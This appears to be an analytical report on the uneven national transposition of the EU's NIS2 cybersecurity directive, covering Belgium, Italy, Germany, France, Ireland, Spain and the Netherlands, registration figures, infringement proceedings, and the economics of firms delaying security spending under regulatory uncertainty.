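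A year after the law took effect, ITdaily's *1 Year NIS2* cited the CCB's view that companies had still not fully accepted the reporting duty. The agency added that it was "here to help, not to punish". That approach may encourage companies to report, but it makes a fine seem less likely.

Italian incident figures are less useful for now. ACN recorded 7% more incidents with a confirmed impact in 2025 than in 2024, but most companies on its list had no NIS2 reporting duty until January 2026.

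### What companies found difficult

Clusit, an Italian information security association, and the Politecnico di Milano asked companies covered by NIS2 which stages of compliance they found or expected to find most complex. Of 185 respondents, 49% chose the procedural measures, 43% the organisational ones and 39% the technical ones. Only 14% chose working out whether the law covered them, and 2% chose registration.

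Almost half of the respondents also worried about meeting incident reporting deadlines when the decision to report involved complex assessments and many people. About a third were unsure which events they would have to report, and 30% worried about having staff available outside working hours.

In the survey, 83% of respondents rated the usefulness of ACN's meetings with companies at 4 or 5 out of 5. ACN's help desk handled more than 45,000 exchanges in 2025, about two for every listed organisation. But the survey was anonymous and online, and people who answer a security association's questionnaire probably take more interest in NIS2 than people at the average food producer. The results are therefore likely to make Italian companies look better prepared than they are.

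Complaints about cost were fairly mild. Clusit also surveyed 84 suppliers that NIS2 does not cover directly. About two-thirds said their customers' needs had led or would lead them to strengthen their security. Only 13% of the 84 feared that this would raise their prices and make them less competitive, while 49% planned to advertise their stronger security. For Belgium, Chambers reports that many companies are still investing "considerable resources" in compliance, but this is a law firm's impression and comes without a figure.

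The CCB conceded in *Europe's response to NIS2*, an article by the security software vendor TheGreenBow, that clearer explanations at the start would have prevented many of the questions it received.

Belgian companies may find the last step the hardest. By November 2025, 75% of entities had chosen a framework, but choosing one takes far less work than applying it. Fabrice Hecquet predicted in Solutions Magazine's *NIS2, a real start… but uneven and often inadequate* that many companies would reach the Basic or Important level in 2026, but only the most mature would reach Essential on time. The option of a remediation plan suggests that the CCB also expects some to miss the deadline.

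### Did passing the law early help?

Companies in Belgium and Italy certainly knew more, sooner. It is less clear that they became more secure, sooner.

The Commission counted Italy as on time, but an Italian company that NIS2 covered for the first time had no enforceable duty to adopt security measures until two years after the EU deadline. Germany passed its law fourteen months late but gave companies no transition period, so German companies had to have security measures about ten months before most Italian ones. The date of Italy's law therefore greatly understates how long companies there had before they were required to adopt security measures.

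Italian companies may have used those two years well. They knew from April 2025 what they had to have in place by October 2026, and eighteen months is about as long as programmes under NIS1 typically took. German companies could read drafts of their law but could not be sure of its final text or date. A fair comparison would need measurements of security in similar companies in both countries, before and after the new laws. Registration totals are not a substitute, because a company can register without improving its security.

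The two states may also have had advantages other than a timely law. Belgium had transposed NIS1 late and Italy had been slow to identify its operators under that directive, but by 2024 each had a central cybersecurity agency that could run a registration portal, answer questions and write detailed requirements. A government with such an agency is probably more likely both to pass its law on time and to have well-informed companies. If so, a late state that copied only the timetable would benefit less from it.

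Moving early could also have cost companies money if other countries then chose different rules. A Belgian manufacturer with an Italian subsidiary, for example, might pay for CyFun certification. The certificate creates a presumption of compliance under Belgian law, but the subsidiary has to meet ACN's list of measures. Much of the work should carry over, since both frameworks draw on the American NIST Cybersecurity Framework, but the company would still have to match the two lists and keep separate records. ISO certification may be safer for a group operating in several countries, because customers and authorities elsewhere already know the standard.

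Companies that comply early could gain if other governments copy Belgium. France's cybersecurity agency has called the Belgian approach a source of inspiration, and a Belgian company with a French site would benefit if France adopted something similar. But early compliers may have to revise some of their work if NIS2 changes, and ACN's annual report lists a Commission proposal to amend it.

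## Germany: a NIS2 law fourteen months late and no transition period

Germany's NIS2 law took effect on 6 December 2025, almost fourteen months after the EU deadline. Security measures and incident reporting became compulsory that day, and companies had three months to register. About 11,500 organisations registered in time, although the government had expected 29,500. The number has grown a good deal since, and the government now treats its estimate with caution.

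### Two bills and an election

The interior ministry was working on the law by 2023, and several of its drafts became public. The fourth, *4. Referentenentwurf vom 07.05.2024* (2024), dates from May 2024, and another, *Referentenentwurf vom 24.06.2024* (2024), followed seven weeks later. The federal government (Bundesregierung) sent its finished bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2024), to parliament on 2 October 2024. The EU deadline was only fifteen days away, so Germany was going to miss it.

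Five weeks later the governing coalition collapsed, and in February 2025 voters elected a new parliament. Bills lapse if parliament has not passed them by the end of its term, so the new government needed a second bill, which it put forward that summer. The Bundestag, the lower house, passed it in November. The law made the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) the supervisor of the companies covered, according to Euro Security's *BSI:NIS-2 implementation* (2025), a reprint of the agency's statement.

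The election probably caused most of the delay. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, commented on the first bill on 27 September 2024 and on the second on 26 September 2025. The second bill took effect ten weeks later. At the same pace, the first would have taken effect in early December 2024, about seven weeks late. The second bill may have moved faster because it was already overdue, but a company planning its budget in October 2024 still had good reason to expect a law within months.

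### What an early starter could have got wrong

The security duties hardly changed between the two bills. The 2024 bill already contained the directive's ten areas of security measures, its deadlines for reporting incidents and a three-month period for registration, so a company that started improving its backups and training its staff in 2024 would have wasted little of that work. Ulrich Plate, a consultant who heads the critical infrastructure group at the internet industry association eco, estimates that three-quarters of the requirements match the ISO 27001 standard (Plate, in *Douglas Adams would love NIS2*).

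It was much harder to know whether the law would cover a company at all. Suppose a furniture maker has 400 employees, 30 of whom run computer systems for other local businesses. NIS2 does not cover furniture, but it does cover this kind of IT service. The company would have reached a different answer depending on which text it read:

- Under the directive, the size rule applies to the whole company, so NIS2 covers it.
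- Under the 2024 bill, only the staff and turnover of the IT service counted. Thirty people are too few, so the company was out, provided the service's turnover was also small.
- Under the law as passed, the whole company counts again, but it can disregard an activity that is "negligible" compared with its business as a whole.

If the IT service is not negligible, the furniture maker becomes a "particularly important" entity, the German term for an essential one, because it has more than 250 employees. A company that relied on the bill in October 2024 might have done nothing, then found in December 2025 that it was in the stricter of the two categories.

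It is unclear whether thirty people out of 400 are negligible. In its comments on the second bill, the Bundesrat distinguished "small" from "negligible", citing sewage works whose solar panels are small but not negligible. The exemption also has a weak legal basis. K&L Gates' *New Cybersecurity Regulations in Germany* (2026), a law firm's client alert, points out that the directive does not provide for it, so a company that relies on it runs some risk that a court will later disagree.

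Other questions of scope were still open two months before the law took effect. The Bundesrat complained that the definition of a waste water company could apply to any firm that collects its own waste water or rainwater. It also wanted lighter rules for companies that provide IT services only as a sideline. The Bundesregierung (2025) promised to look at the waste water definition but rejected the request on IT services as incompatible with the directive. It agreed to examine two of the Bundesrat's 21 points. It turned down a proposal on fake online shops partly because it had no time left to work on it.

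### Duties in December, a portal in January

The law took effect the day after its publication. Heuking's *NIS-2* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that companies had to have appropriate security measures in place and report significant incidents within 24 hours from that day on. They also had to work out for themselves whether the law covered them, because the BSI does not check this automatically. Belgium and Italy had phased in at least some of these duties, but German companies had only a few weeks between the Bundestag's vote and the date the law took effect.

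The Bundesrat had warned that organisations that had only just started looking at NIS2 might not be ready in time. The bill gave hospitals five years to submit proof of their security, and the Bundesrat wanted something similar for smaller health care providers, such as large radiology practices. The government refused because the BSI would check such providers only after an incident or other sign of trouble. It also refused to give publicly owned IT companies an extra year, saying the directive did not allow it.

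The abrupt start mattered less to operators of critical infrastructure, which already had security duties under older German laws.

Companies also had little time to register. The deadline was 6 March 2026, three months after the law took effect, but the BSI's portal opened only on 6 January, which left two months to use it. A company first needed a government business account, which required a certificate sent by post from ELSTER, the online tax system. It then had to enter its contact details, sector and public internet addresses, among other things.

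### From 4,500 registrations to 20,141

By mid-February only 4,500 organisations had registered. On the afternoon of the deadline, a BSI spokesperson said about 11,500 had registered, more than 4,000 of them in the previous week (heise online's *BSI*). The later counts in the table come from the security firm SCHUTZWERK's blog post *NIS-2 Registration* (2026), Born's *Doch keine NIS2-Registrierungslücke; Kuriose Änderung am KRITIS-Dachgesetz* (2026) and Löw's *Ein Jahr NIS-2* (2026).

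| Date in 2026 | Registered | Share of the expected 29,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 4,500 | 15% |
| 6 March (deadline) | About 11,500 | 39% |
| End of May | About 15,000 | About half |
| 1 July | 19,058 | 65% |
| End of September | 20,141 | 68% |

After the deadline, the BSI wrote to industry associations that it expected companies to finish registering by 31 July. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) noted that the letter only stated this expectation and warned of closer scrutiny afterwards, without formally extending the deadline. A company that registered on 20 July had therefore been breaking the law since March and could be fined up to €500,000. Many people nevertheless took the letter for an extension. SCHUTZWERK called it a "new deadline" and a "grace period", and Born also wrote that the deadline had moved.

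By December 2026 the BSI had become stricter. Löw reports that it was contacting organisations it believed should have registered, and had taken steps towards opening proceedings that could lead to fines. From 2027, the BSI will also use the portal to ask each new registrant when the law first applied to it. Until then, it can be hard to tell a company that is registering a year late from one that the law has only just begun to cover because it hired its fiftieth employee.

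The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, called the first year a success and pointed to steadily rising numbers of registrations and incident reports. But a few weeks earlier, the agency's annual report, *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026), had found that many organisations greatly overestimated their resilience and were adopting even basic measures slowly or not at all. The report covers all kinds of organisations, so it does not show how those under NIS2 are doing.

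### Why so many missed the deadline

Confusion about who had to register is the best-supported explanation. Plate bases it on many conversations with managers, who were often unsure which criteria applied to them. Some corporate groups did not realise that a subsidiary running IT for its sister companies could itself count as a service provider. *NIS2* (2026), an article the law firm SKW Schwarz published on the day of the deadline, gives similar examples from the firm's clients, including landlords who supply their tenants with internet access and companies that sell electricity generated on their office roofs.

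Consultants and law firms may exaggerate this kind of doubt because they earn money from it, but there is other evidence of it. Bitkom, the digital industry association, asked for clear criteria on which companies the law covers in *Umsetzung der NIS2-Richtlinie* (2024), its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register. People have opened the BSI's online self-check more than 560,000 times. Many of them were probably consultants, suppliers or repeat visitors, but the total is about 19 times the number of organisations the government expected to register.

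The awkward portal can explain only a short delay. BDI's *NIS-2-Umsetzungs- und Cybersicherheitsstärkungsgesetz* (2024), the main industry federation's entry in the same register, called for a fully digital registration process, but the certificate comes by post. A company that first tried to register in the last week of February could therefore easily have missed the deadline, but it would have been done by April. Plate also considers the BSI's instructions clear, and more than 4,000 organisations finished in a single week.

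The size of the registration shortfall depends on whether the government's estimate of affected companies was too high. In August 2026 the government said that the figure in its bill, 29,850 companies, was only an estimate by the Federal Statistical Office based on data from 2019 to 2022. The interior ministry denied that registrations were far behind expectations. The government also used a much lower number in the 2024 bill, where it calculated the law's benefits by multiplying the savings per company by 14,500 affected companies. It may have counted only companies that still had work to do, but the gap is a reason not to treat either figure as exact.

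Figures from Belgium and Italy suggest that the higher estimate was about right. Belgium had 4,000 covered organisations on its register by November 2025, and Germany has about seven times as many people, which would give 28,000. The same calculation from Italy's list of 21,800 gives about 31,000. These estimates are rough because the countries have different industries and Germany's states regulate their own administrations separately. The exemption for negligible activities should also lower the German total somewhat. Plate knows of companies that registered as a precaution despite real doubts that they had to, so the 20,141 registered probably include some that the law does not cover. SKW Schwarz thinks the true number of covered companies is well above 30,000. Several thousand companies are probably still missing from the register, and the BSI's efforts to pursue them suggest that it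 thinks so too.

Companies also had little reason to fear a fine. According to SKW Schwarz, the BSI had said repeatedly before the deadline that it would not yet punish late registration. A company that waited faced no penalty in March and stayed off the supervisor's list a little longer. Plate contrasts this with banking, where companies complied with the Digital Operational Resilience Act much faster under a strict supervisor. But banks were used to close supervision long before that act, so the comparison can't show how a food producer would react to the same pressure.

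The timing of late registrations only partly supports the idea that threatening fines works. If SCHUTZWERK's rough figure for May is right, about 4,000 organisations registered in June, possibly because of the BSI's letter. But only about 1,100 registered from July to September, a period that included the date in the letter, and there was no rush like the one in March. Perhaps the companies that had still not registered did not believe the warning, or did not know it was meant for them.

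It is plausible that years of delay had taught companies to wait, but this explanation has the least direct evidence. Waiting did save money, since the 2024 bill put the cost to business at €2.1 billion once and €2.2 billion a year, or roughly €70,000 and €74,000 for each of the 29,850 companies. German lawmakers also gave companies a recent example of a dropped deadline. A related law on the physical protection of critical infrastructure required operators to register by 17 July 2026. An amendment published on 28 July, as part of a law on false claims of paternity, removed that date without setting a new one, according to the security expert Manuel Atug, whom Born quotes.

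Plate draws the opposite conclusion from the delay, arguing that companies had three years to prepare because they had known the main requirements since December 2022. Some clearly did not use that time, but companies also register late in countries that passed their laws on time. About 57% of the German organisations on the register in September 2026 had signed up by the March deadline. The equivalent figure for Belgium, measured eight months after its deadline, was about 60%. If Germany's true total is closer to 29,500, only 39% registered on time, and its record looks clearly worse than Belgium's. Even then, the delay would be only one possible reason, because Belgian companies had almost eleven months between the adoption of their law and the registration deadline, while German companies had less than four.

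## Ireland, France, Spain and the Netherlands: no complete NIS2 law when the Commission went to court

The Commission sent letters of formal notice over NIS2 to 23 states, including Germany, in November 2024. In July 2026 it took the four that still had no complete law, Ireland, France, Spain and the Netherlands, to the Court of Justice. The Dutch law took effect five weeks later. The other three had still not finished passing theirs at the start of December 2026, more than two years after the deadline.

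### From 23 late states to four

The Commission took the second step on 7 May 2025, sending reasoned opinions to 19 of the original 23 states. Another 15 left the procedure over the next fourteen months. On 8 July 2026 the Commission referred the last four to the Court because they had not notified full transposition, according to *The Commission is taking Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands* (2026), a summary of the announcement by CDE Almería, a university documentation centre.

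Press counts from the months in between can be incomplete. For example, Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors* (2025) named eight states without rules in August 2025 but left out Germany, whose law came four months later.

The Commission asked the Court to impose a lump sum on each state, plus daily fines until that state notifies full transposition. The amounts were not yet known in July. The €2.8 million in the headline of *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (The Irish Times, 2026) is an estimate by Aon, an insurance and risk advisory firm. *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay* (Kitson, 2026) explains that Aon applied the Commission's published method for calculating sanctions, and that daily penalties would be added to this sum. If the case reaches judgment, €2.8 million is therefore closer to a minimum than to a likely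 total.

France, Spain and the Netherlands were already facing court action over a companion directive on critical entities, which covers sabotage, terrorism and natural disasters as well as cyberattacks. It requires each state to name the key organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, and NIS2 treats every organisation named this way as an essential entity, whatever its size. The Commission referred the three states to court in spring 2026, along with Bulgaria, Luxembourg, Poland and Sweden. Agence Europe's *European Commission refers seven Member States to CJEU* dates the referral to 29 April, while *Brussels Takes Seven Member States To Court Over CER* (2026), a blog post by the research and advisory firm Forrester, gives 7 May.

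| Country | Progress by the referral in July 2026 | Latest step by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | Senate and an Assembly committee had approved the bill | Assembly passed the bill on 17 November; the two houses still had to agree on a text |
| Ireland | Draft published in 2024 | Government published the finished bill |
| Spain | Cabinet had approved a preliminary draft | Parliament dissolved, with an election called for 29 November |
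| Netherlands | Lower house had approved the bill | Law in force since 15 August |

### France: a full agenda and a dispute over encryption

The French bill was well advanced long before the Commission went to court. The Senate adopted it in March 2025, and a special committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, followed in September. The full Assembly took another fourteen months to vote on it.

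The French government had planned to debate its NIS2 bill in an extraordinary session in July 2026, but left it off the agenda. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for digital affairs, then gave September as the earliest date, according to L'Informaticien's *La transposition de NIS 2 reportée à nouveau*. The debate was next set for 7 October, but the day before, Boero (2026) reported in *La loi NIS2 encore reportée, nouveau camouflet pour la cybersécurité en France* that it had been postponed again.

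The bill finally got debating time because the Assembly was about to reject the national budget. On 4 November, the prime minister's office said that if deputies voted down the revenue half of the 2027 budget, it would use the time set aside for the spending half to debate cybersecurity (LCP, *Comment le rejet du budget 2027 pourrait débloquer l'examen d'une loi*, 2026). Deputies took up the bill the following week and passed it on 17 November by 464 votes to 64.

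There were three reasons for the long wait. The agenda was crowded, and the bill transposes three directives at once, which gave deputies more to examine. The third reason was Article 16 bis, which bans backdoors, hidden ways into software that bypass its encryption. The domestic intelligence service objected because it wants "controlled technical access" to messages to prevent terrorism and espionage. The dispute was still going on in November, when RTL's *15.000 entreprises concernées, débats sur le chiffrement* (2026) reported that the bill was reviving the argument over encrypted messaging.

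It is hard to say how much of the delay the dispute caused. The margin of the vote suggests that the bill never lacked support, and the debate took little more than a week once it began. The government sets much of the Assembly's agenda and could probably have found that week earlier, but its open dispute with its own intelligence service gave it a good reason to put the debate off. Thousands of French companies were therefore waiting partly because of a clause banning backdoors. NIS2 requires companies to have a policy on cryptography, but it does not require such a ban.

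The bill would raise the number of organisations with stronger cybersecurity duties from 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000, according to LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026). After the November vote, deputies and senators still had to agree on a common version.

### Ireland, Spain and the Netherlands

The Irish government published a draft bill in 2024. Its summer 2026 programme listed the bill for priority publication, with the note "work is ongoing" (Law Society Gazette, *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill*, 2026). When the Commission went to court, Ireland described the bill as close to final, and the minister expected to notify transposition by the end of 2026. The finished bill came out only in early December, leaving parliament less than a month to pass it by that date.

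Part of the reason is probably that the bill does much more than transpose NIS2. Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026) explains that it gives the National Cyber Security Centre a legal basis for the first time, with powers such as deploying sensors to detect threats. Twelve authorities will supervise companies in their own sectors, with the centre in the lead. Agreeing on such an arrangement takes time, and each authority will need staff who understand cybersecurity.

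In January 2025, Spain's cabinet approved a preliminary draft law proposed by the ministries for the interior, defence and digital transformation (esmartcity.es (2025)). A year later it was still a draft. *NIS2 Implementation in the EU*, by two lawyers at Uría Menéndez, López-Lapuente and Montilla Castile (2026), reported that the government had chosen an urgent procedure and expected to send the bill to parliament by the end of March.

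The parliament was then dissolved early, and 89 government bills and 220 other proposals lapsed, according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026). Most had been stuck in committee for months or years, so even after a bill reached parliament, companies would have had little idea when it would become law. The next government will have to introduce a NIS2 bill in the new parliament. As in Germany, an election means that a delay of months may now last years.

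The Dutch government fell in June 2025 and voters elected a new parliament that October, which probably delayed the NIS2 law there too. But Dutch bills do not lapse at an election, so parliament could continue with the same text. The lower house approved it in April 2026, and the upper house did so in time for the law to take effect on 15 August, according to Telecompaper's *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August*.

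The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested in 2025 that some governments had underestimated the work and started too late, or had more urgent things to do. This is a guess, but a plausible one for Ireland and Spain, where the drafting itself took a long time.

### What companies could do without a law

Operators already covered by NIS1 kept their old duties. In France, even if all 500 organisations with existing duties stay in scope, they will make up only about 3% of those covered by NIS2. French food producers and waste companies were usually not covered by any earlier regime.

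National agencies offered some help before the laws existed. The French agency, ANSSI, published an online test that companies could use to check whether NIS2 was likely to cover them. The Dutch agency opened a voluntary register in October 2024, and the Irish agency published draft guidance on security measures in 2025. Companies could also read the drafts of their national laws but, as in Germany, these were a better guide to the security measures than to which companies would be covered. López-Lapuente and Montilla Castile noted that Spain's draft departed from the directive in several places and could still change.

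In Pinsent Masons' experience, some companies did little until a final law was in force, while others started large compliance programmes knowing that the details might change. The firm thinks the choice depended on a company's attitude to risk, how mature its security was, whether NIS1 had covered it and how many countries it worked in. The firm gives no numbers, so its account doesn't show how common each response was.

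Pinsent Masons advised companies to record what they had decided and why. It expected authorities to be more lenient with a company that had considered its risks and chosen a proportionate response than with one that had not started. The advice is easy to follow, but the leniency is a law firm's prediction about authorities, some of which had no powers yet. Aon also urged Irish companies not to wait for the law. Both firms earn money when companies start early, but it is fair to say that attackers will not wait for parliament to pass the law.

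### One security programme for three countries

Suppose a group runs private clinics, with 400 employees in Belgium, 300 in France and 40 in Ireland. All three subsidiaries use the same patient records system. In October 2025 the board has to decide on a security programme for the group.

The Belgian subsidiary knows its obligations. As a large health care provider, it is an essential entity. It has had to report incidents for a year, and it must submit its first evidence by April 2026 and reach the full level by April 2027.

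The French subsidiary will almost certainly be an essential entity too, once France has a law. The full Assembly will not vote on the bill for more than a year, although the board might reasonably expect it to pass within a few months because the Assembly committee has just approved it.

It is less clear whether NIS2 covers the Irish subsidiary. Its 40 employees put it below the usual threshold of 50, but the EU's definition of company size normally adds the staff of linked companies, which would raise the count to 740 and bring it into scope. NIS2 lets states consider how independent a subsidiary is, including whether it has its own systems. This subsidiary has no systems of its own, so an exception looks unlikely, but the answer depends on the Irish law. Pinsent Masons lists the treatment of corporate groups as one of the two least clear areas of the directive's text.

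The board could start in Belgium alone and wait to cover the other countries until they pass their laws. Suppose that extending the Belgian programme to France and Ireland would cost €90,000 now but €150,000 later, because consultants would have to return and staff would have to change the shared system twice. Extending it now would then be cheaper unless the French and Irish laws forced the group to redo more than €60,000 of work.

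That would be two-thirds of the added work, which is hard to imagine for backups, staff training or multi-factor authentication but quite possible for paperwork and certificates, because each authority decides what proof it will accept. The board would therefore probably do best to adopt the same security measures everywhere but pay for an outside assessment only in Belgium.

The shared records system strengthens the case for starting early, because an attacker who gets in through a poorly protected clinic in Ireland may reach the Belgian patients' data, and the Belgian subsidiary would then have to explain this to its authority. A group with separate systems in each country would lose less by waiting. So would a group without the Belgian subsidiary, since it would have no fixed deadline and no existing programme to extend.

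Incident reporting is harder to standardise. If ransomware shuts down the system in November 2025, the Belgian subsidiary has to send a warning within 24 hours. The French and Irish subsidiaries have no NIS2 duty to report it, although data protection law may require them to report a breach of patient data. The group can still write one procedure built around the 24-hour limit and add the French and Irish authorities to it later.

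### Amending NIS2 before every state had transposed it

On 20 January 2026, when the four states were fifteen months late in transposing NIS2, the Commission proposed changes to the directive. It said the changes would make the law clearer and make it easier for companies to comply with its risk-management rules. Officials have said that the lack of clarity contributed to the late transposition, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*.

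In April 2026 the Spanish parliament sent Brussels a formal comment on the proposal to amend NIS2, its *Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2026), although Spain had not yet written the directive into its own law. Late governments cannot wait for the amended version, because the Commission is suing them over the current one. They have to pass a law now and may have to revise it a few years later.

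That revision could be years away. NIS2 took two years from proposal to adoption, and states then had 22 months to transpose it. At the same pace, the EU would adopt the amendments in early 2028 and national laws would be due in late 2029. A short set of amendments should move faster than a new directive, but they are also a directive, so states could transpose them late too.

The proposal adds short-term uncertainty for companies. A company near the edge of the law's scope now has some reason to hope for lighter treatment, and one about to pay for a certificate may wonder whether a simpler form of proof is coming. Either company has much less reason to delay basic security measures, since simpler rules are unlikely to make backups or access control unnecessary.

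The amendments would also align NIS2 with a planned revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, under which member states would phase out designated high-risk suppliers from critical infrastructure. The Record mentions Huawei and ZTE as likely examples. A company that buys their network equipment in 2026 might have to replace it early, so it makes sense to postpone the purchase or choose another supplier, even if the company wants to comply with NIS2 as soon as possible.

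The amendments will reduce uncertainty later on if they settle which companies NIS2 covers and what those companies must prove. Companies in Belgium and Italy will then have to adjust programmes they have already paid for, while companies in the late states may have less to redo, a small benefit of the delay that nobody could have planned on in 2024.

### Do penalties speed up laws?

States rarely pay these fines. According to The Record, they usually pass the missing law while the case is under way, and the Commission then withdraws the case. This could mean that the threat works, or that court cases take so long that most of the laws would have passed by then anyway.

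The drop from 23 late states to four fits both explanations. The Commission pursued every late state, so it left none alone for comparison. The individual histories give little sign that the referral itself made much difference. The Dutch lower house had already voted in April, Ireland had set its end-of-year target by the time the case began, and the French bill advanced when the budget failed. A wave of cyberattacks may also have helped in France, where a subsidiary of the postal group La Poste announced shortly before the vote that attackers had stolen the contact details of 22 million people. Spain dissolved its parliament within three months of the referral. The earlier letters and opinions may have had more effect, but their effect is harder to observe from outside.

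Fines do not seem to prevent the next delay either. Ireland had to pay €4.5 million for transposing the EU's telecoms code three years late, and was then late with NIS2. Spain was also late with NIS2, after the Court ordered it in 2021 to pay €15 million plus €89,000 a day for not transposing a data protection directive. Aon's figure of €2.8 million for Ireland is small compared with what the law will cost businesses. At the German government's estimate of about €70,000 per company, it equals the one-off cost of compliance for 40 companies. A daily fine that ran for years would add up to much more, but a government can stop it by passing the law.

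Forrester expects companies to bear the consequences, though it offers no data. It predicts that states will hurry through their laws implementing the directive on critical entities to limit the fines, and that supervisors will then name companies faster and give them shorter grace periods. Pinsent Masons made a similar argument about NIS2 in 2025, also without data. It said governments usually give companies time to adapt, but may be less willing to when the main requirements have been public for years.

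Belgium and Italy passed their laws on time and phased in the duties, while Germany was late and gave no transition period. In the Netherlands, registration became compulsory the day the law took effect, in the middle of the summer holidays. Two days earlier, 2,942 of the 8,000 to 10,000 organisations covered had registered, roughly a third (Monterie, 2026, *Helft organisaties mist deadline registratie Cyberbeveiligingswet (NIS2)*). Days after the deadline, more than half had still not registered, which the governing party D66 called worrying (Monterie, 2026, *Helft NIS2-organisaties mist deadline*). Belgian companies had five months to register and German companies had three.

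These are only four countries, and an abrupt start may have causes other than haste. A government that has missed the deadline may believe, as Germany's did, that the directive no longer allows it to give companies more time. Italy phased in its duties over a long period and the Commission still counted it as on time, which suggests the directive is more flexible than that. The French and Irish parliaments could also phase in duties, but the daily fines would stop as soon as the countries notified their laws, whether or not companies were ready.

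## Whether firms held back security spending while they waited

Companies in Spain and Ireland have been able to read NIS2 since December 2022, but at the start of December 2026 neither country had a law to enforce it. Economic theory gives good reasons to expect them to put off part of their security spending, though the evidence that they did is much weaker. Surveys by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, show that security budgets held up through 2024, but the surveys don't yet cover the first full year after the missed deadline.

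### What a company gains by waiting

The option value of waiting is what a firm gains by putting off an unrecoverable cost until it knows more. For example, a waste company in Spain might be quoted €100,000 for a NIS2 programme in January 2025. €60,000 would pay for backups, staff training and multi-factor authentication, which the company will need under any national law. The other €40,000 would pay for an audit and a reporting system built around the government's preliminary draft. The company expects a final law in a year and thinks there is a 50% chance that it will differ enough from the draft to make the €40,000 a waste.

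If the company buys everything now, it has an even chance of paying for the audit and the reporting system twice, so it should expect to spend €60,000 on them. If it waits for the law, it will spend €40,000. Waiting saves €20,000 on average, so the company should delay this part of the programme unless having it a year earlier is worth more than that, perhaps because the audit would find weaknesses before an attacker does.

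More generally, a firm gains by waiting when p × C is larger than B, where p is the chance that the final law makes the purchase worthless, C is the purchase's cost, and B is the value of the protection it would provide over a year. If a clearer draft cut p from 50% to 10%, the waste company's expected saving from waiting would be only €4,000.

The calculation for the €60,000 is simpler because no national law will make backups worthless. Waiting a year saves the company only that year's interest and running costs. If a year of better backups and training is worth more than that, the company should buy them now, whether or not a law is coming.

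Companies also tend to ignore losses that fall on other people, as the Commission argued when it evaluated NIS1. Suppose a year of the audit and reporting system is worth €15,000 to the waste company and €10,000 to its customers. The total of €25,000 is more than the €20,000 the company saves by waiting, but it will still wait because it counts only its own €15,000.

A company may also delay because nobody can fine it yet. Even if it knew the final text of the law, it would save a year's running costs by starting a year later, which the German government's estimate puts at about €74,000.

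A company that is waiting because it is unsure of the final text would probably buy the general security measures early and the country-specific ones soon after the law passes. A company that is waiting because nobody will punish it would probably put off both, and may go on doing so after the law passes. The many late registrations in Germany, where the text was already final, fit weak enforcement better than an unsettled text, though doubts about the law's scope also played a part.

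### Power companies under uncertain rules

Economists have tested the theory on electricity companies, whose plants are expensive and hard to convert to other uses. In *Investment under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ishii and Yan studied investment in US power generation from 1996 to 2000, when states were deciding whether to restructure their electricity industries. As with NIS2, companies had to guess what each legislature would do and when.

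Companies invested less in new power plants in states where restructuring was more uncertain. Ishii and Yan modelled the decisions of major independent power producers, once with the value of waiting and twice without it, and found that including it could change the estimated effect of restructuring on investment. Their comparison of states can't rule out other causes. For example, a state that was slow to decide might also have had less need for new plants.

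*Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey 2017) had a better comparison group. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule. Starting in 2010, the rule would require coal plants in eastern states to give up two permits instead of one for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that it should not cover them. Owners of plants in those states did not learn until December 2008 that the rule would apply in Florida and Texas but not in Minnesota. Owners of plants in the other states were more certain that they would have to comply.

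Dorsey found that after the announcement, plants in the three states reduced their emission rates by significantly less than plants elsewhere. They were less likely to install scrubbers, which are large systems that remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas, and more likely to buy permits or burn coal with less sulphur, which left them free to choose differently later. After the ruling, plants in Florida and Texas became relatively more likely to install scrubbers. Without the court case, plants in the three states could have installed pollution controls sooner and saved up to $386 million on permits.

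The difference in emissions remained when Dorsey looked only at companies that ran plants both in the three states and elsewhere, so more reluctant owners probably did not cause it. Plants in the three states had not behaved differently under earlier pollution rules.

The burst of investment after the ruling fits the theory, but the effect on companies waiting for NIS2 was probably smaller. A plant in Texas had a real chance of escaping the rule altogether, whereas most companies in the sectors NIS2 covers could expect a law eventually and were unsure mainly about its date and details. Dorsey's estimate therefore reflects both the value of waiting and the tendency of companies to prepare less for a rule that may never apply to them. Scrubbers also cost far more than the average NIS1 programme.

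American plants were also rewarded for starting early, because they could save unused permits from before 2010 and use or sell them under the stricter rule. Plants covered by the programme cut their emissions by more than half between the announcement and the start date. European companies got no similar reward for following NIS2 before their country had a law.

A government's past behaviour may also affect investment. Dorsey describes a 2012 study by Fabrizio of US states that required the use of renewable energy. These requirements increased investment on average, but by significantly less in states that had previously reversed regulations.

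Companies sometimes invest despite regulatory uncertainty. In *Regulatory Uncertainty*, Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009) studied companies that generated 80% of Germany's power and faced uncertain rules under the EU's emissions trading system. They found three reasons these companies invested anyway: to secure resources that would help them compete, to make better use of resources they already had, and to relieve outside pressure.

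All three could apply to NIS2. A company might hire a security specialist before all its competitors need one, build on an ISO 27001 certificate it already holds, or act because its customers expect it to. But a case study can't show how much more these power companies would have invested under settled rules.

### Security budgets up to 2024

ENISA's yearly surveys are the best source on what companies covered by NIS2 spend. *NIS Investments 2024* (Drougkas, Komzaite and colleagues, 2024) is based on phone interviews with 1,350 organisations, 50 in each member state, about their spending in 2023. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025) covers spending in 2024 and is based on interviews with 1,080 organisations between May and August 2025.

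| | Spending in 2023 | Spending in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations surveyed | 1,350 | 1,080 |
| Median security spending | €1.4 million | €1.5 million |
| Average security spending | €6.7 million | €6.9 million |
| Security as a share of the IT budget (median) | 9% | 9% |
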